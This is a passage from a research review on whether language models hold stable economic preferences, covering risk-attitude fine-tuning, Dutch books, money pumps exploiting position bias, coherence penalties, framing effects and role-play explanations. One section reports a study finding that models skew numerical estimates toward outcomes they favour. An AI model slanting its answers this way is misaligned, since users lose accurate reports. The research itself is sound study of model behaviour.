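In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared three ways to change the risk attitude of six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first used prompts that described, for example, a cautious retiree or an aggressive trader, with five wordings for each attitude. They measured the effect with a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance, on which a score of 18 or less counts as low and 33 or more as high.

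They then put up to 40 example choices generated from a target utility function in the prompt and asked the model to follow the same attitude. Adding more examples did not bring the model's choices between new lotteries closer to the target.

Finally, they fine-tuned the models on choices generated from six target utility functions. Some targets used the formula

u(x) = (x^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

which becomes log(x) when θ = 1. A chooser with θ = 1 values an equal chance of $100 or $200 at $141, less than the expected $150. With θ = −5, the same gamble is worth $179, so the chooser is strongly risk-seeking.

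Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to write the letter of the target's choice, while direct preference optimization (DPO) taught it to favour that letter over the rejected one. After DPO, the models matched 85% to 98% of the target's choices between new lotteries, compared with 58% to 97% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO did better in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. Even the true utility function predicted only 94% to almost 100% of the target's choices, because they included random error.

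These percentages are an imprecise measure of the risk attitude a model learned. Two choosers with similar risk aversion would pick the same option in most lotteries, so a model could match 90% of one chooser's decisions while having the other's preferences. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by estimating β directly.

The DPO-trained models also matched the target in 71% to 94% of cases on lotteries with four options, where guessing would give 25%. Training had a much weaker effect on the survey, based on the scores of four models.

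| Model | Neutral prompt | Cautious prompt | Aggressive prompt | Trained, θ = 1 | Trained, θ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 | 24.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math (7B) | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 27.5 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama (8B) | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

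Prompts moved the survey scores much further than training did, but the amount varied widely between models, so an operator could predict the direction of the change but not its size. Training gave close control over lottery choices, but only part of the change carried over to survey questions about money. On a separate questionnaire, training one model towards different risk attitudes changed its answers about financial risks more than those about health, ethics, recreation and social life.

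Wang, Li and Chen provide good evidence that training can change a model's preference. But they do not report whether the trained models made the same lottery choices when the order or wording changed, so their results are not good evidence that training makes the preference stable across such changes.

### Dutch books and money pumps

Inconsistent answers can cost money if someone trades on them. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair according to the model's probabilities but together guarantee it a loss. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a fund will gain value this year and a 50% probability that it won't. At those probabilities, a fair price is $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the fund gains, and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bettor who sells the model both tickets at these prices collects $1.10 and pays out $1, whether or not the fund gains.

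The same trick works when a model gives one event two different probabilities because its description changed. If the model assigns 60% to "the fund gains value" and 50% to "the fund ends the year above its current price", a bettor can buy a ticket on the event from the model at $0.50 and sell one back at $0.60. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) calls this a test of extensionality, the requirement that an event's probability not depend on how the event is described. Extensionality is the equivalent of invariance, applied to beliefs instead of choices.

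The loss per ticket is a poor guide to the total loss, because a bettor can raise the stakes. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives a limit for a related case, in which a model's current prediction differs from the average of its predictions after an update. If the total variation distance between the two is D and the bets can't exceed what the model can pay, the largest guaranteed loss is D/(1 + D) of its initial wealth. With D = 0.1, that is about 9%.

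A money pump does the same with preferences, through a series of trades. In the earlier example of two inconsistent budgets, the agent paid 100 for each bundle, although each would have cost 80 at the other budget's prices. A trader who bought both bundles at the lower prices and sold them to the agent would earn 40 on sales of 200.

Position bias could create a money pump even if the model's preferences contain no cycle. Buchanan and Foster estimate that being listed first adds as much to a portfolio's appeal for Gemma 2 (9B) as about 2.9 points of return. If two portfolios have equal utility and the model always takes the option with the higher score, it should accept a swap that costs up to 2.9 points whenever the new portfolio is listed first. A trader could then list the old portfolio first and charge the model again to swap back. This assumes that the position effect is constant, that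 the trader controls the order, and that nothing limits the number of swaps. An operator can remove most of the danger by fixing the order or capping the number of trades.

### Penalties that need no labelled answers

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes training models to avoid such losses. A developer would generate questions, collect the model's answers and calculate how badly they violate the axioms of probability or choice. The size of the violation would serve as a penalty during training or as a score in a test. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the calculation only compares the model's answers with one another.

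For probabilities, the penalty is the best guaranteed profit from a Dutch book:

L(p) = max over b of [min over ω of Σᵢ bᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the bettor's stake, which is negative when the bettor sells a ticket. The term 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. The inner minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is taken over the stakes to make that profit as large as possible. The limit on total stakes keeps the profit finite. If the model gives a probability of 60% to a gain and 50% to no gain, the bettor's best stakes are −½ on each, which earn 0.05 in both outcomes, so the penalty is 0.05. By a theorem of de Finetti, the penalty is zero exactly when some coherent set of probabilities fits all the answers.

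For budget choices, Andrews suggests measuring inconsistency by 1 − CCEI. A measure based on money pumps is positive whenever choices violate GARP, but it can jump when a choice changes slightly, which makes it less convenient for training. The CCEI changes smoothly, but it can equal 1 despite a violation if a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random avoids this problem under mild conditions.

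A model can have a CCEI of 1 under each of two wordings and still make choices that reflect opposite preferences, so a penalty of zero under one prompt doesn't imply that the choices will stay the same under another. Pooling the answers to several descriptions of each problem, as Andrews recommends, would penalize many of these conflicts, but two wordings can still produce different choices that don't violate GARP. A penalty on the difference between the answers, like Buchanan and Foster's penalty on the two orders, would catch these cases too.

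Coherence also doesn't determine which preferences a model has. As Andrews stresses, a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function, so a developer needs another way to teach it what the client wants.

Andrews reports no experiments, so the proposal shows how to calculate the penalties but not how well they work. The related evidence Andrews cites mostly concerns probabilities. Chandak and colleagues (2025), for instance, found that training a model to forecast real events reduced its exploitable inconsistencies, although the training did not target them. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) takes up the training experiments that Andrews left out, using bettors that have limited resources and can learn to exploit the model.

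### Options without training

An operator can start by stating the client's objective in the prompt, which worked much better in the mock shop than an instruction to ignore position. However, the operator has to find out what the client wants, and the model may apply the objective too strongly. In the shop, telling GPT-4.1 that the user was price sensitive made it almost six times as responsive to price, which may be more than a client intends. If the operator can write the objective as a formula, an ordinary program can make the choice and the model only has to read the product data.

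Randomizing the order takes almost no effort and stops any seller from gaining a lasting advantage from its position in the list. But it doesn't improve individual decisions much. A model with a strong position bias will still often choose the worse option when that option happens to land in the position it favors. In a real shop, shuffling also discards any useful information in the original ranking.

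Asking the model again with the options swapped doubles the number of calls but shows which choices depend on order. In Buchanan and Foster's test, this would have flagged 14% of the trade-offs between return and risk. The operator can then send the flagged cases to a person or apply a fixed rule, such as taking the cheaper option.

The choice rule with a position term shows what the second question gains when answers are random draws. If the model answers independently in the two orders, the odds that it picks the better option both times, relative to the worse one both times, are

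exp((κΔV + α)/τ) × exp((κΔV − α)/τ) = exp(2κΔV/τ)

The position term cancels. With κΔV = 0.5, α = 1 and τ = 1, a model asked once, in random order, picks the better option 60% of the time. When its answers to the two orders agree, they are right 73% of the time, but they agree in only 42% of cases. An operator who repeats both questions until the answers agree would need 4.7 calls on average. At temperature 0, repetition would never resolve a disagreement, because each prompt would always produce the same answer. Where the log-odds are available, the mirrored correction gives a choice after two calls.

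Discarding choices that depend on order can remove most of the data, as it did when Llama 3.1 (70B) compared product descriptions. A second question can separate a preference from position bias. To find out whether it also leads to better purchases, researchers would have to compare the final choices with what the client wanted.

Lists need more calls than pairs. With eight products, an operator can move the last product to the front after each call, so that every product occupies every position once in eight calls. Testing different wordings takes further calls, since a choice that stays the same when the options are reordered may still depend on a phrase. For a choice between two options, three wordings in two orders take six calls. The cost of these calls is small for a pension investment, but it may exceed the possible saving on a box of staples.

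## Bounded rationality or absent preferences

People's choices also change with presentation. In one experiment, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine receiving $1,000 and then choosing between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. Most took the sure $500. In a second version, people imagined receiving $2,000 and then choosing between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most chose the gamble. Both versions offer the same outcomes: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman described a similar reversal in choices about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people chose the certain outcome when the options were stated as lives saved, and the gamble when they were stated as deaths.

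Paul Slovic, one of the two psychologists behind the 1971 study of preference reversal, took such results as evidence that people often construct their preferences while they answer. The economists Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein later developed a theory of choice with frames. A frame f is a feature of the presentation that shouldn't matter, such as the order of a list, and c(A, f) is the choice from a set of options A under that frame. An observer can collect every option that the chooser picks under at least one frame:

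C(A) = {x : c(A, f) = x for some f}

Suppose three funds charge fees of 0.5%, 0.8% and 1.5%, and an investor buys the first one on the list that charges less than 1%. The choice depends on the order, but C(A) contains only the two cheaper funds, so an observer can infer that the investor cares about fees. Economists call this bounded rationality, which means pursuing a goal with limited time, attention or ability to calculate. If the investor always bought the first fund, whatever its fee, C(A) would contain all three funds, and the observer could infer nothing about fees. Both investors violate invariance, so a violation alone doesn't show that a chooser has no preferences. The options a chooser rejects under every frame are more informative.

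### Four explanations and their predictions

Researchers have explained the unstable choices of language models in four main ways:

- Human-like biases. Models pick up people's biases from text. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, hold a version of this view. The best evidence is that models often answer classic psychology questions as most people do.
- A stable preference plus error. Random error and position bias distort an underlying ranking, as in Buchanan and Foster's choice rule. The best evidence is that position decided none of their choices with a dominated option.
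- Context-dependent stances. A model has several sets of preferences, and the context selects one. Trhlik and colleagues found that a change of writing task affected one model's answers more than light rewording did.
- Role-play or artefact. The answers have no stable preference behind them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a model plays characters and has no preferences of its own. Khan and colleagues consider its answers largely a product of how the researcher asks.

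The last explanation combines two claims, which the table separates because they make different predictions. A model that plays a character well should choose consistently as long as the character stays the same, whereas a choice that is an artefact can change with any detail of the question.

| Explanation | Which choices shift | Direction of the shift | Effect of meaningless changes | Prediction of behaviour in other tasks |
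|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like biases | The ones that shift in people | Same as in people | Small where people don't react | About as good as for people |
| Stable preference plus error | Close ones | Depends on position and chance | Limited to close choices | Good after correcting for error |
| Context-dependent stances | Clear ones too, if the context changes | Fits the context | Smaller than that of context | Good in similar contexts |
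| Role-play | Clear ones too, if the character changes | Fits the character | Small unless they suggest another character | Good for the same character |
| Artefact | Any | No general pattern | As large as that of meaningful changes | Poor |

The explanations can also be true of different models, or of one model in different tasks.

### Do models make the mistakes that people make?

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve models 16 questions that psychologists and economists had used to document human biases. Six were about preferences, including the choice about $1,000 and $2,000, and ten were about beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. The models dated from 2022 to 2024 and included a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one from each of four developers. The researchers asked each question 100 times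 and classified each answer as rational, human-like (the mistake that most people make) or neither. The table shows the share of human-like answers to the preference questions.

| Bias | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risk in gains but seeking it in losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Weighting losses more than equal gains | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
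| Distorting probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging each gamble in isolation | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoiding bets with unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Extra impatience about immediate rewards | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The same models were mostly rational on the ten belief questions. Gemini gave mainly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude to eight each, and Llama to five.

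Newer and larger models looked more human-like in their preferences and more rational in their beliefs. The new large models gave human-like answers to preference questions 27 percentage points more often than the older models, and rational answers to belief questions 41 points more often. On preference questions, the new large models also gave rational answers 33 points less often than the smaller models of their generation, and human-like answers 22 points more often, though the 22-point difference was not statistically significant. The preference estimates are based on only six questions.

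The question about $1,000 and $2,000 is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The sure amount equals the gamble's expected value in both versions, so a risk-neutral chooser is indifferent and can take the sure amount in one and gamble in the other without contradiction. Bini and colleagues counted only the sure option in both versions as rational. They also used only one prompt for each question. Since these questions are famous, a model may have learned the typical human answer from a textbook.

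Less familiar tasks gave mixed results. The large models' forecasts of the next value in a random series were nearly rational. Telling the models more about how the series worked made their forecasts more biased, although the same information had not changed people's forecasts. In another task, models decided how much to invest in stocks after seeing charts of their prices. People tend to invest more when the visually striking days on a chart have high returns. By Bini and colleagues' estimates, only Claude 3 Opus did the same. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro invested slightly less in such stocks, although the smaller models from the same developers had avoided them more strongly. Bini and colleagues still concluded that larger models respond to these charts in a more human-like way.

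Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, makes models' preferences more human-like. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) had earlier found signs of the opposite in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, which used opinion surveys to compare the original Llama 2 models with versions trained this way. The trained versions reacted less to most of the wording changes that bias people, and more to typing errors, which don't usually affect people's answers. In later work on risky choice, Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models mostly followed expected payoffs where people did not, which also casts doubt on the trend towards human-like preferences.

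Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, tested nine models on standard economic games and, for each game, analysed only the models that first passed a competence test. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed the test for gambles. The models that qualified were generally less averse to losses than people and less inclined to reject unfair offers, but much more impatient. These models are now obsolete, but the competence test is still useful, because a model's choices in a game aren't evidence of its preferences if it can't follow the game.

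### Corrective prompts and copied answers

If models have learned human biases, a reminder to be rational might reduce them. Bini and colleagues added one sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. A sentence about being an ordinary retail investor lowered the share of rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points. Ross and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 to seek or avoid risk did not reliably change its behaviour, and neither did asking it to reason step by step, but giving it one worked example did.

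On the three questions about prospect theory, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which brought no significant improvement over the single sentence. They also tried a summary of prospect theory with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes. This lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and raised the share of human-like answers by about 20. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but the models may instead have copied the behaviour in the summary, despite the instruction to avoid it.

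Yechiam and Tarabeih tested this kind of copying in GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 (72B). The models could accept or reject coin tosses that would either win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. A chooser who gives losses λ times the weight of gains accepts a toss when λ times the loss is less than $6, so the loss must be below $6 at λ = 1 and below $4 at λ = 1.5.

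Before choosing, the models read about an invented experiment. In one version, most people rejected any toss with a possible loss of $4 or more, and in the other, most accepted possible losses of up to $6. A model that copied the majority would have an estimated λ of 1.75 after the first version and 0.93 after the second. Qwen's averages nearly matched these values, at 1.74 and 0.93 to 0.94. GPT-4o's changed much less, from 1.22–1.26 to 1.07. Changing the experiment's stated size from 43 to 10,583 participants made little difference.

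The models also read abstracts of real research on loss aversion, with similar results. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 without an abstract, 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 after one that reported almost none. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies. But the prompt restricted the models to the information in the abstract, and a model could reasonably treat this as a request to answer like the people in the research. The result fits role-play as well as learned bias. To tell the two apart, researchers could give models new choice problems and collect the human answers only afterwards, so that there were no published answers to copy.

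### Are the shifts limited to close choices?

If a model has stable preferences but makes some errors, presentation should matter less as the options become more unequal. Another experiment by Yechiam and Tarabeih tested this with two imaginary currencies of equal value. The models read that people preferred 11 units of one currency to 12 of the other. They then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units, with equal chances of either currency. When the sure amount was also 10, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it only if it came in the popular currency. When it was 5, half the lottery's value, 17.0% still did so.

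Copying became less common when it cost more, as this explanation predicts, but it continued even when it cost half the money. Qwen's coin-toss choices are also hard to explain as ties, because rejecting an even chance to win $6 or lose $4 gives up $1 in expected value. GPT-4o fits the explanation better. When it answered all the coin tosses together instead of separately, the information about people affected only its answer to the fair toss, which could win or lose $6.

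In a variant of the currency experiment, the models read that people preferred 12 units of one currency to 11 of the other. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would make the same choice, but the models still favoured the first currency about as strongly as before. Yechiam and Tarabeih consider this illogical. However, the prompt also said that people tend to treat the currencies differently, so a reader could sensibly guess that the examples were meant to show which currency people prefer.

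Large shifts between prompts don't settle the question either. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a vote in which individual and group interests conflicted. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time in the first version and 68.8% in the second. If they were nearly indifferent, even a weak cue could have produced this difference. Researchers would need to measure the strength of the models' preferences separately, for example by finding how much compensation would make them switch.

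Tjuatja and colleagues used the spread of a model's answers to measure how firm its opinions were. People with firm opinions react less to wording, so the researchers expected models with more varied answers to shift more when the wording changed. They found no such link in seven of the nine models. This counts against the idea that those older models have stable preferences and express them with some error. However, a model that always picks answer A looks certain by this measure even if it has no opinion.

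### Meaningful and meaningless changes

Tjuatja and colleagues also compared how models respond to wording changes that bias people's answers and to three kinds of misspelling that don't. All nine models reacted significantly to at least some of the misspellings, and none showed the human pattern across all five biases tested. This is good evidence that human-like bias doesn't fully explain the models' sensitivity to such changes, at least in the survey answers of models from 2023. However, some of the misspellings scrambled nearly every word, so the models may have misread the questions.

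The strongest evidence for an artefact comes from Khan and colleagues. They gave five models 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey. The choice of format could therefore change which country a model's opinions appeared closest to.

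Khan and colleagues' experiment with cover letters supports the artefact explanation less well. A meaningless change to the rating scale, from four points to five or six, moved the ratings by 0.06 on average across the six cultural dimensions. Changing the model's role between hiring manager, applicant and career coach moved them by 0.21. A new role can justify a different rating, although they treat both changes as trivial. Context-dependent stances and role-play both predict that the role will have the larger effect.

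When Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o express indifference between lives in different countries, it answered "No preference" for every pair. They infer that forcing the model to choose had created the ranking that Mazeika and colleagues reported. But someone who values all lives equally would also answer "No preference" every time, so GPT-4o may have a stable preference for equality.

On a less favourable interpretation, GPT-4o may have learned that "No preference" is the acceptable answer but still favour some countries when that answer isn't available, as people sometimes do in surveys on sensitive topics. Unequal numbers of lives would help to distinguish the two interpretations. A model that values lives equally should choose to save 11 people in one country over 10 in another, whichever countries they are, instead of answering "No preference".

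### Characters and what they have in common

Shanahan and colleagues explain role-play with the game of 20 questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and keeps it in mind, but a language model can give answers that fit its earlier ones without choosing an object until the end. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. By analogy, the model keeps a range of characters open throughout a conversation and never settles on one. Each new line of text narrows the range.

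The same test could apply to preferences. After a model has made several choices between funds, a researcher could ask for the highest fee it would pay and regenerate the reply many times. If the answers ranged from 0.2% to 2% and were all consistent with the earlier choices, the model had probably not settled on a limit before the question. If the answers stayed near 0.5%, even in new conversations, something stable must be producing them.

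Whatever is stable could still be a character the model is playing. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, before the training that turns them into assistants. If this training makes the same helpful assistant appear in almost every conversation, role-play and a stable preference would lead to the same choices. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the difference between playing an agent and being one matters less once the model can send emails or use other tools.

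*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) argues that people also play roles but have a stable self behind them, while a language model lacks even the biological needs that all animals share. Choice experiments can't detect a self, but they can test whether a model's choices in different roles have anything in common. Trhlik and colleagues found that rankings of outcomes stayed very similar across writing tasks, although the trade-offs changed. The similar rankings could have come from either one preference that adapts to context or a set of similar characters.

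### Transfer to other tasks

A preference that appears across different tasks is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the question. So far, preferences have mostly not carried over from one task to another. The models Abels and colleagues tested were generous in choice tasks and selfish in games. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues found that an internal change that altered risk-taking in one game had almost no effect in the other. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found stronger and more coherent preferences in more capable models, but only for a single kind of choice, so their finding doesn't settle the matter.

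Poor transfer also occurs in people. Khan and colleagues had models answer a values survey as residents of 65 countries, then grouped the countries by those answers. Groups based on one or two cultural dimensions barely resembled groups based on all six, and the same was true of data from real people. If one value is a poor guide to another even in people, a model's failure to generalize from one kind of choice to another is weak evidence that it has no preferences. Failure to generalize to the same kind of choice in a new setting is stronger evidence.

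*Value Leakage* (2026) tests for preferences indirectly, by asking models to estimate a quantity. A note tells the model that the researchers will donate to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. In some versions, the two sides benefit different charities. A model optimizing only for accuracy would give the same estimate if the causes were swapped. The study tests eleven versions of the note on four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and concludes that models' values influence their answers. This is better evidence of a preference than the answer to another direct question would be, though a model playing a kind assistant might skew its estimates in the same way.

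### Is predictable choice enough?

According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if they explain its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) uses this view to argue that some behaviour of language models is evidence that they have beliefs and desires. On the interpretationist view, if a utility function predicts a model's choices, the model has the preferences that function describes, whatever produces the choices, including role-play.

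It is hard to decide how much behaviour the utility function has to predict. Suppose it predicts 95% of new choices under the prompt used to fit it, but only 55% when the options swap places. A better explanation might be that the model usually picks the first option, which is not a preference about portfolios or prices. An interpretationist can agree, because interpretationists look for the explanation that best fits the behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a similar point about dispositionalism, a related view on which having a desire means being disposed to act in certain ways. A dispositionalist has to look at all of an AI agent's behavioural dispositions to decide whether it has desires, and its answers to one prompt are only a small part of them.

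A fair requirement is that a preference attributed to a model should predict its choices whenever a change gives it no reason to choose differently, as with a new order or an equivalent wording. Requiring correct predictions in every context would be too strict, since people would fail as well; a cautious investor may be a reckless driver. In Buecheler and colleagues' test with two identical products, GPT-4o met the fair requirement, because a preference for low prices predicted its choices in either order. The choices of Llama 3.1 (8B) were just as predictable, but only from list position, so they gave no evidence that it preferred lower prices.
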